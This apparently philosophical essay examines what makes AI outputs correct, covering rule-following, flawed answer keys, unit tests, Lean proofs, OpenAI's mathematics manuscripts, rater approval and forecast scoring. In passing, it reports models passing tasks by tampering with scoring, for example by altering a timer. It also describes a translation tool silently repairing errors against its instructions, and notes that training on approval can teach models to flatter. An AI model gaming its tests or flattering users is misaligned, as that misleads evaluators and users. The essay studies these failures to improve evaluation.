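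Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by comparing people with a fragile glass, which is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person's disposition to add might extend to numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person could add the largest numbers only if she had something like a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

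Jared Warren's version counts only what people say in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and sober, so it excludes drunken mistakes. But a clear-headed person who answers with sums might still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly, and it is hard to define "normal" in a way that excludes this possibility without assuming that she means addition.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function, and claims that this account avoids Kripke's objection without circularity. Even if that is right, an account of what a machine computes does not settle whether the machine is computing what it should.

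The functional reply is that a machine should add if adding is its function. Baker (2009) argues in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that the norms by which artefacts malfunction are part of reality, not just of how we think about them. Burgess warns that "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. Hearts pump blood, but if evolution has no purposes, he says, pumping isn't what hearts are for. Millikan answers that selection sets the standard, but any history of selection is finite. The sums that training rewarded also fit a function that differs from addition only beyond the training examples, so selection did not favour either function.

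David Lewis thought the difference between adding and quadding lay in the functions themselves. Addition is the more natural candidate because adding means doing the same thing however big the numbers get, while quadding means switching to something else. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis is simplest. That objection has little force for a calculator, because nobody thinks a calculator knows what it means. An engineer who finds a mechanism that adds digit by digit and carries, with no part that checks for large numbers, has good reason to expect it to produce sums. Kripke's sceptic could still redescribe the mechanism, but his redescription wouldn't help anyone predict what it will do.

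Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we stop looking for a fact about the individual. A community may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his wrong answers look like ordinary slips. This helps people avoid a grocer with quus-like habits. But communities are finite too, and none will ever add the largest numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a charge of incoherence. Even if "Jones means addition" states no fact and serves some other purpose, it still has right and wrong uses. Something must determine which uses are right, and the sceptic can ask his question again about that.

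Some philosophers conclude that meaning something by a word is a basic fact that nothing else explains. Kripke found this view desperate and mysterious, and it would be even harder to believe about an adding machine.

### Which rule, and is it the sum?

A grader can mark an answer without settling any of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which "125" is the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is metalinguistically correct if the speaker means addition by "+", because her rule then requires the sum.

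The user's question determines what counts as a right answer, whatever rule the machine is following. If a machine following quus instead of addition printed 5 when a user asked for the sum of 68 and 57, its answer would be wrong even though it had followed its rule correctly. If it slipped and printed 125, the answer would be right despite the slip.

If the puzzle threatens all meaning, it threatens the answer too, because the answer depends on the user's word "sum" meaning sum. If nobody meant anything by any word, she wouldn't have asked a question, and 5 wouldn't be a wrong answer to it. But then the sceptic, who needs addition even to define quus, wouldn't have said anything either. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything self-defeating. His sceptic starts with what people meant in the past because he couldn't hold a conversation while doubting what words mean now.

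Written reasoning can also be checked without knowing what rule, if any, the model was following. The chain about the test tubes is in English and ordinary arithmetical notation, so a grader can show that its second step is invalid.

### Can a model's proof justify a theorem?

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) use quus to argue that a model's proof can never give us properly mathematical justification. Their argument doesn't depend on models being unreliable. A standard test for large prime numbers can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, yet mathematicians don't count a pass as a proof. But they have largely accepted the 1977 proof of the Four Colour Theorem, in which a computer checked more cases than people were willing to check by hand. So reliability alone can't distinguish mathematical justification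 from other kinds.

They argue that a model generalises from a finite set of examples, and any such set fits deviant concepts as well as the intended one. A model might have learned something like addition, except that 2 + 2 = 5 on the 1,389th line of a proof. However many proofs it has got right, the next could reveal the difference. At best, they say, we could be almost certain that it hadn't learned a deviant concept, which is the sort of confidence the test for primes gives.

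The same could be said of human mathematicians, but Tanswell and Berg argue that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that deviant concepts are rare among them and easy to correct. Models lack this common ground with us, and they already go wrong in ways nobody can predict.

This answer weakens Tanswell and Berg's claim that the argument would survive any improvement in reliability. Anyone could take a deviant step, so the case against models in particular depends on evidence that they actually behave strangely. Much of that evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that later models do much better. If models went for decades without a deviant step, they would still differ from humans biologically, but their record would start to count in their favour.

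The argument is also more about trust in the author than about the proof. Suppose the model has the deviant concept. If the concept leads it to write 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, a reader can see that the line is false. If the concept affects no line of the proof, every step is valid as mathematicians read it, and the theorem follows. Tanswell and Berg grant something close to this when they say that a checked proof would seem to be as good as any other.

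Tanswell and Berg argue that human checking of a model's complicated proofs is largely an illusion. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at this, and they get worse as mistakes become rarer. Some studies suggest that mathematicians who review a proof look at its overall strategy and rely on the author to get the routine parts right, but a model can make errors in those parts and present them in fluent, confident prose. Tanswell and Berg don't think proof-checking software removes the difficulty, because a model would still have to translate the informal proof into the software's language.

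This is persuasive as a warning about refereeing, though they concede that the claim about human checking is too general to test directly, and some eye-tracking evidence suggests that mathematicians do read line by line. But it doesn't support "never". Mathematicians accept the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, even though it runs to thousands of pages and the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, all of them fixable. If a proof that no individual can check in full is good enough when people write it, the difficulty of checking a model's proof can only be a matter of degree. A model's short proof that several experts have read closely seems to justify its theorem as well as any other short proof does.

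### Norms of coherence

Validity is a standard for the steps in an argument, not for which beliefs to hold. Someone who finds that her beliefs entail a falsehood can give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the falsehood. Philosophers describe this pressure to revise one's beliefs with coherence norms, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that these norms apply to some models and not others. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can't be, because the norms don't apply to it. To decide whether they apply to a model, the researchers assume that its internal states represent something and ask what those states are supposed to achieve. For example, a belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that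 one is the head chef of a French restaurant.

A model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when it captures its training data. The data contain contradictions, so making the model coherent could make it worse at prediction. On one view, such a model has no beliefs and isn't subject to norms of coherence. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's states a new aim, fitting the world, and the norms then apply. The world contains no contradictions, so states that aim to fit it shouldn't contain any.

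They extend this to degrees of belief, or credences. Let a be the total probability that a model responds to "Is it the case that p?" with some form of yes, and d the probability that it responds with some form of no. Then:

**credence in p = a / (a + d)**

If a is 0.6, d is 0.2, and the remaining replies are evasive, the model's credence in p is 0.75. Suppose its credence in not-p, measured the same way, is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25 when they should add up to 1. We can see why this is a problem by scoring each credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the scores. A lower total is better.

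| Credences in p and not-p | Total if p is true | Total if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. A system therefore has a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it aims only to match its data.

Hofweber and colleagues admit that human ratings may tie a model to the raters' beliefs instead of the truth. They also point out that most models face two demands at once, so when a model tuned for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or may have learned its contradictory data well.

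A grader doesn't have to decide whether a model is subject to any norm, because either way, two outputs that contradict each other can't both be true.

### Rival logics

Logicians disagree about which steps are valid, even when they agree on the conclusion. One example is a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 is an example. If it is irrational, then taking a to be that number and b to be √2 makes aᵇ equal to 2. This proof is valid in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, because it assumes that √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational without showing which. Intuitionists still accept the conclusion, because √2 to the power 2 log₂ 3 is 3 and they can show that √2 and 2 log₂ 3 are both irrational.

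Logicians also disagree about what follows from a contradiction. If a laboratory has one record that tube 15 contains lead and another that it doesn't, classical logic allows a chatbot to infer anything from them, including that the moon is made of lead. Paraconsistent logics don't allow that inference. Defenders of classical logic reply that the inference is harmless because the two records can't both be true, so it can never lead from truths to a falsehood.

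All the parties can agree that valid steps preserve truth, but they differ over what truth is and which situations count. A realist about numbers thinks √2 to the power √2 was already rational or irrational before anyone could prove which. An intuitionist who follows Dummett thinks a mathematical claim is true only if someone could in principle prove it. To settle that dispute, someone would have to establish or refute Dummett's argument that people can't understand truths that nobody could possibly recognize. The dispute about contradictions depends on whether a situation can be inconsistent, as a set of files can, or must be a way the world could be. Testing AI systems won't decide either question. When the choice of logic affects the verdict, a grader should say which logic she is using, as she would with a theory of representation.

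## What answer keys, tests and proof checkers measure

A computer can compare an answer with a key, run a program or check a formal proof without human judgement. But people write the key, decide what the program must do and choose the statement to be proved. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong verdict, even if the computer works reliably. Every test in common use relies on some human judgement, though some rely on it much less than others.

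### A key with ten mistakes

Suppose an examiner writes a key for 100 questions and gets 10 answers wrong. System A answers every question correctly, so its answers differ from the key on those 10 and it scores 90. System B answers 85 of the other 90 correctly, but on 8 of the 10 it gives the same wrong answer as the key, so it scores 93.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the key's 90 right answers | 90 | 85 |
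| Matches with the key's 10 wrong answers | 0 | 8 |
| Score | 90 | 93 |
| Questions answered correctly | 100 | 85 to 87 |

System B's true total is uncertain because its answers to the last two questions might be right, or might be wrong but different from the key's. A system outscores a perfect one if the number of the key's mistakes it repeats is greater than the number of mistakes it makes where the key is correct. System B outscores a perfect system because it repeats 8 of the key's mistakes and makes 5 where the key is correct.

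This could easily happen with a language model. If the key's mistakes are common misconceptions, a model trained on human text will tend to share them, and a model that saw the key during training may reproduce its answers. A score above 90 would show that System B had matched some of the key's mistakes, but only to someone who knew how many the key contained.

Tests written by experts also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may have been in the wording of the questions rather than in the answer key. But if every error had made the key's answer wrong, a perfect system could have scored at most 58% on the old version.

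People can also misread an accurate key. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that he had marked a problem "open" when he personally didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published work he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The labels accurately recorded what Bloom knew, and the mistake was to read them as claims that no one had solved the problems.

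### Tests for programs

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a user asks for a function that multiplies a sample's weight by its concentration of lead, and the test supplies 10 and 0.32 and expects 3.2. A function that always returns 3.2 will pass, while one that multiplies correctly but returns "3.2 mg" will fail, even if the user never said whether to leave out the unit. The computer makes both comparisons correctly, and the errors come from the programmer's choice of inputs and expected result.

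SWE-bench Verified gives models real bug reports from software projects and runs tests on the code they write in response. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, where such tests are more likely to turn up, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept bad code, because models tend to pass those. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, found about 30% of the tasks broken.

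Even when tests run as intended, people sometimes have to decide what counts as a pass. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating, and METR doesn't consider them robust.

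A simplified case shows how the gap can arise. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes four as intended, passes three by tampering with the scoring, and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below 20 hours, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above 20 hours. The record of which tests passed is the same either way. Someone has to specify the task, but whether a run completed it then no longer depends on that person's choice. If the task was to make a program faster without touching the timer, a run that altered the timer didn't complete it.

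### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A user doesn't have to understand the proof or trust its author, but does have to trust the checking program and the machine that runs it.

She also has to check what the proof assumes. A Lean file can compile while part of a proof is missing, because the word "sorry" stands in for anything the author hasn't proved yet. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces every result a theorem depends on and reports any "sorry" it finds. The program can also list the axioms the theorem relies on. Lean's standard axioms support classical logic, so an intuitionist could agree that the theorem follows from them and still deny that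 it has been proved.

The harder matter is whether the formal statement says what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For a walker on a path that includes both its ends, it means that some point on the path is the highest. The paper compares three attempts to write the theorem in Lean:

- The faithful version says that if the set isn't empty, it contains a point at which the function is at least as high as at every other point.
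- A second version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty. It is false, because an empty set has no points and so no highest point.
- A third version says that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself.

Lean should never accept a complete proof of the second version, so repeated failure to prove it might alert somebody to the missing condition. The third has a one-line proof, and people could then cite it as if it were the famous theorem. A checker therefore protects better against a false translation than against a true one that says too little.

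Venturim and colleagues found a similar slip in a real project. The original paper claimed that a single constant works in every case, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case, as if "one dose is safe for every patient" had become "every patient has some safe dose". Engineers who verify software know this problem well. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the specification many times before it matched what they wanted.

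Comparing the English with the Lean takes judgement from someone who understands both, but that judgement doesn't determine whether the translation is faithful. The third version fails to state the theorem about maxima even if every reviewer approves it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, that claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

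OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

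Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but that he also expected some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs with no Lean version. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model succeeds.

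A Lean formalisation can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean formalisation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds discrepancies. In one lemma of the written proof, OpenAI claims to control the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result uses m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

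Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean hasn't checked the written proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Translating a proof into Lean can hide a mistake, as a simpler example shows. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that relied on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because when x is 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but the argument that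 the user submitted is still wrong.

This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until the checker accepts it, and nothing compares the result with the original reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, gives some idea of the effect. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so an unfaithful translation was about eleven times as likely where the student had made a mistake. In 12 cases the tool silently repaired a small error by the student, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, because the code wouldn't compile otherwise, even though its instructions were to preserve such errors.

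Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. Their claim is about all possible texts and doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking one lemma. The researchers checked theirs by hand and used GPT-6 Astra to help locate the discrepancies.

A proof checker can't test some claims about a proof, such as whether it is original. OpenAI had said that its model formalised each of the ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Only people who knew the literature could notice this, because a proof can be valid without being original. In other cases, nobody outside the company can check the proof.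 In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided whether it was correct. The proof is already either valid or invalid, though other mathematicians can't find out which for now.

### Raters and model graders

Most of what chatbots write can't be checked with an answer key, program or formal proof, so somebody has to read it and judge whether it is correct. In 2021 *Truthful AI*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI and two Oxford institutes, proposed a way to organise this judging. It proposed that AI systems should make only true statements, whatever the systems believed. Since nobody can enforce that perfectly, it suggested that evaluators penalise "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably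 likely to be false. Specialised bodies would assess systems before and after release.

Critics replied that fact-checkers already have too much discretion. "Vaccinated people can't spread the virus" is false on a strict reading and an exaggeration on a loose one, so a checker can be harsh or lenient by choosing the reading. Critics also feared that a political faction could capture an evaluating body and train AI systems to repeat its party line, a danger the proposal acknowledged. Deciding how to read a claim before judging it would reduce checkers' discretion. It wouldn't stop a captured body from giving false verdicts, but that complaint assumes that official verdicts can be false.

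Approval is a poor substitute for truth even when raters are honest. Reynolds observes that what raters like is itself a fact, which a model can be trained to track very accurately. A model that flatters its users has learned something true about people but may still give them false answers. Ratings are evidence about the subject only if raters have checked the facts rather than responded to how confident an answer sounds.

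Developers now often use language models as graders instead. Venturim and colleagues used two models to judge whether statements in Lean matched 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three published papers, and combined the judgements with a mechanical check for missing proofs. The system classified 91.8% of the items correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol, but the errors were of opposite kinds. Of the items that the system with Gemini reported as fully formalised, 17.9% weren't. With GPT-6 Sol, the system never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the items that were fully formalised. Only seven items were, so the percentages are rough. Someone who plans to rely on a formalisation would still prefer the second kind of error, because it leads to extra work rather than false confidence.

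The experiment measured correctness against the verdicts of two people who had discussed every item until they agreed, so the models' scores depend on another answer key. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising textbooks, has human auditors make the final decision on whether a statement is faithful, because a model reviewing another model's work may miss the same errors.

### Was the key wrong, or did better judges disagree with it?

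Realists see benchmark corrections as support for their view. They say that calling an entry in an answer key wrong means measuring it against something outside the key, the facts the question was about. Their opponents say that people with better information disagreed with those who wrote the key, and everyone adopted the better-informed answers. On this account, the correction replaced worse judgement with better, without anyone comparing the answers directly with reality.

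This is an accurate description of what happened. Auditors are people, and a later audit may overturn their findings. The realist's argument refutes the view that an answer is right because it matches the current key, but it doesn't refute the view that correctness depends on ideal judgement, which also provides a standard beyond the key.

The opponents need to explain what makes the second group's judgement better. As with ideal judges, "better" can't just mean "right more often", and careful, well-qualified auditors can still be wrong. Their most promising reply is that better judgement would survive further scrutiny. But they would then have to explain why any number of further reviewers would keep finding the sign error in OpenAI's manuscript. The obvious explanation is that the sign is wrong, and was already wrong on 6 October, when the company thought the manuscript fit to publish.

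A mathematician writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that her subject rests on objective truth, and that for centuries mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus. These remarks are compatible if truth is the standard and consensus is how mathematicians test whether a claim meets it. An intuitionist can accept this distinction too, because agreement doesn't turn a mistaken proof into a proof.

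Some corrections are not evidence for realism. Suppose a programming task doesn't specify whether to round the result, but the test requires rounding. An auditor who repairs the task by adding "round to one decimal place" could just as well have changed the test, so her repair doesn't show that rounding was correct all along. She did discover that the test required something the task didn't mention. That is a fact about the two texts, and it would be true even if she hadn't noticed it.

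### Inherited constraint and live correction

An answer key improves only if someone can find its mistakes. Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to its subject when a mismatch between the two can affect whether a system produces the output, or whether people later correct or withdraw it. A model trained on chemistry papers has "derivative answerability" because it inherits the effects of corrections that chemists made before its training ended. This helps it give the melting point of lead, but not the amount of lead in a particular test tube this afternoon, because adding lead to the tube doesn't change the trained model. "Live answerability" requires some way for a new mismatch to affect the current output, such as an instrument that sends its readings to the model.

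Training a model on text doesn't guarantee that it inherits corrections aimed at truth. Propagandists, for example, correct one another to please an audience or a party. A model trained on their work inherits those corrections, which have little to do with whether the claims are true.

A live route may still fail to repair anything. Reynolds sets five conditions for what he calls corrective control. Suppose a chatbot reports the lead in tube 14 from a laboratory record, and a second instrument checks the figure:

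1. Target access: changes in the subject must reach the system. The second instrument has to test the tube itself, since a stored copy of yesterday's reading wouldn't reflect any change.
2. Detectability: the system must be able to register the mismatch, for instance by comparing 3.2 in the record with 2.3 on the display.
3. Independence: the check must not simply repeat the original error, as it would if someone had calibrated both instruments with the same faulty sample.
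4. Attribution: the mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response. "The record for tube 14 has two digits swapped" is more useful than "Something is wrong".
5. Effective uptake: the system must be able to change the output for the better in time. If the staff ignore every alert, the first four conditions achieve nothing.

All five have to hold along the same path. A laboratory doesn't have corrective control if one instrument can detect errors but people act only on alerts from another.

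Independence is easy to overlook because a checker's overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers, and two checkers each give 90 correct verdicts. The first checker makes all 10 of its errors by approving the model's mistakes, so it catches only 10 of the 20. The second approves 2 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 8 good answers, so it catches 18. Reynolds recommends measuring how often a checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, along with how often it rejects correct answers.

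His distinction also clarifies what training with a proof checker or unit tests achieves. During training, errors can change the model, and all five conditions may hold to the extent that the tests are good. When training ends, the model keeps what it has learned, but its errors no longer have a way to change it. A model that learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's laboratory figure is right. Similarly, a user who points out a mistake may correct a chatbot for the rest of a conversation, but the correction won't carry over to the next one unless something stores it.

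Reynolds offers this as an account of how systems detect and repair errors, and leaves open what truth is. Its predictions are largely untested. He concedes that a simpler theory, based only on how much relevant information a system receives, could predict some of the same results, and says it should replace his if it does equally well on new cases.

### Separating the facts from approval

People usually approve of true answers, so a test that measures approval will often seem to measure truth. To find out which one a test measures, an investigator needs cases where they differ. In the case of lead, she could prepare samples of known composition and give raters laboratory reports on them, half with deliberate misprints. A chatbot that relies on the reports will then give some false answers that the raters have good reason to accept. The test will mark those answers wrong if it measures their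 accuracy and right if it measures whether the raters believe them.

She should also vary the approval while keeping the facts the same. For example, she could put the same figure in a hesitant sentence and a confident one, or next to a note that the user expects a different number. If the verdict changes, something other than the lead is affecting it.

Reynolds proposes a related experiment on medical questions. Some have answers in published guidelines, and others require a current measurement of a particular patient. Access to documents should help mainly with the first group, and a measuring instrument mainly with the second. If access to documents improved both groups equally, that would count against his claim that different routes correct different errors. It might also be a sign that the graders were rewarding answers for sounding well sourced.

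Auditors can do something similar with existing benchmarks by correcting the key and checking which systems had agreed with its mistakes. Correcting the key in the earlier example raises System A from 90 to 100 and lowers System B from 93 to at most 87, which shows that System B owed its lead to errors it shared with the key. Auditors should examine a random sample of passes as well as failures. To test a tool that translates proofs into Lean, they can give it proofs with known mistakes and count how many it turns into valid ones.

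Whoever prepared the samples might be wrong about what they contain. Having a second laboratory check them with a different method would make such a mistake less likely.

These experiments can show that a test measures something other than its actual raters' approval. They don't rule out the view that correctness is what ideal judges would accept. Defenders of that view would predict the same readings as a realist, because they can say that ideal judges would rely on exactly those tests that respond to added lead.

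## Questions that may have no judgement-independent answer

Philosophers disagree about whether anything besides judgement makes moral claims and verdicts of taste correct. One reason is that an experimenter can add lead to a sample and see whether a test responds, but she can't add wrongness to an action, or funniness to a joke, while leaving everything else the same. Similar doubts arise about philosophical arguments and about the probabilities in forecasts.

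### Forecasts

Suppose a chatbot prints, "There is a 70% chance that the city will ban lead pipes by the end of next year." The claim that the ban will happen and the probability assigned to it need separate standards of correctness. The claim about the ban has an ordinary truth condition. Some philosophers think that claims about an open future are neither true nor false until the event happens or fails to happen. Even on their view, the city council's actions will settle whether the claim is true, regardless of what the forecast's graders think.

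The probability is harder to grade, because 70% is compatible with either outcome. The usual approach is a scoring rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, a common version is:

**Brier score = (p − x)²**

Here p is the announced probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

| Announced probability | Score if the city bans lead pipes | Score if it doesn't |
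|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If the ban goes through, the forecast of 0.9 scores better, but that doesn't make 0.9 the correct probability. If the best-scoring forecast were the correct one, the correct probability of everything that happens would be 1, and anyone who expressed doubt would have been mistaken.

What the rule does achieve is to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately gives the ban a probability of q but announces p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so:

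**expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)**

Her announcement p affects her expected score only through (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals her belief q. If she believes 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.21, and announcing 0.9 gives 0.25. Some simpler rules encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome x, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 0.7 but only 0.3 from announcing 1.

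A single probability, even an honest one, can be correct or incorrect by itself when the event has a known physical chance. An atom of lead-210 has a half-life of about 22 years, so the chance that it decays within that time is 50%, and a chatbot that says 70% is wrong whether or not the atom decays. Nobody knows of a physical chance like this for a council vote. If a chatbot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the outcome of the vote, perhaps the evidence about the council supports one particular probability, in which case 0.7 could be correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks. But many philosophers believe that two people with the same evidence can reasonably assign different probabilities, provided that each person's probabilities are coherent. If so, 0.7 might be one of several acceptable answers.

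A long record of forecasts can be assessed for calibration. A system is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a fact about the record, but a calibrated system may still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second system that forecasts 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, if also calibrated, has an average of about 0.085. The second system is clearly better, although nobody has shown that any one of its probabilities was correct.

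Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened. Suppose the council forbids new lead pipes but lets residents keep their old ones. If the forecasting question said in advance that a ban on new pipes would count, the event happened, and an official who rules otherwise is mistaken. If the question didn't cover this case, the official has to choose a reading, and the forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the ban counts and 0.49 if it doesn't. Asking instead whether most members of a named panel will say that the city has banned lead pipes avoids this problem. The panel's votes determine the answer, but someone who miscounts them still gets it wrong.

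### Taste and helpfulness

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a joke and it replies, "This joke is funny." On a response-dependent account, the reply is correct because of how suitable people respond to the joke:

**A joke is funny exactly when, and because, suitable listeners in suitable conditions would be amused by it.**

If a joke is funny because suitable listeners are amused by it, their amusement determines whether it is funny rather than detecting it. But an individual rater can still be wrong. Suppose suitable listeners are adults who speak the language and haven't heard the joke before, and nearly all of them would laugh. A rater who has read the joke forty times that afternoon marks a chatbot's reply that it is funny as incorrect. He really is bored, but his verdict is false, and it would still be false if every rater on his shift were equally tired of the joke.

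On this account, whether the joke is funny depends on minds in much the same way as whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. The listeners laugh at the joke but needn't have any opinion about the chatbot's reply, so the reply can be correct whatever anyone judges about it. A different account might say that a novel is good if ideal critics would judge it good. The correctness of "This novel is good" would then depend on the judgement of ideal critics, rather than that of whoever is grading.

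David Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* that helps explain what makes a judge suitable. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says the same but for a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that the two men could taste something the others missed, but it doesn't show that a hint of leather makes a wine worse, so it wouldn't refute a drinker who enjoyed the leather.

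A defender of response-dependence therefore has to say whose responses count. As with Wright's best judges, she can't choose people because they give the right answers. If she chooses them by age, language or experience, the answer may depend on her choice. When teenagers laugh at a joke and their grandparents don't, we have to specify an audience for "This joke is funny", just as we have to specify a comparison group for "Malik is quite tall". If a suitable audience divides evenly, there may be no answer to whether the joke is funny.

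Helpfulness is only partly a matter of taste. A clinician treating lead poisoning might prefer short, friendly replies to long, stiff ones, and that preference largely determines which style suits her. But a reply with the wrong dose won't help her treat the patient, however much anyone likes it. Raters who choose the more helpful of two replies may be judging which one they like or which one would help with the task, and their choice alone doesn't show which.

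### Four verdicts on "That was wrong"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a water company found dangerous levels of lead in a well and hid the results from residents. The chatbot replies, "That was wrong." Four positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, explain this reply differently.

| Position | What the reply does | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
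| Realism | describes a moral fact | yes, if hiding the results was wrong whatever anyone thinks |
| Constructivism | applies principles that people would accept under a suitable procedure | yes, if those principles forbid hiding the results |
| Expressivism | expresses disapproval | not as a description, though someone who shares the disapproval may call it true |
| Error theory | attributes a property that nothing has | no |

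Realists can explain why whole societies may be mistaken about morality. People who lived among slave owners and approved of slavery were wrong, and realists can accept this as literally true. Realists have more difficulty explaining how anyone finds out the moral facts. Two people can agree about every measurement and document in the case of the well and still disagree about whether the company did wrong. Realists can reply that people know theorems without measuring anything, but mathematicians have proofs, which usually end their disagreements.

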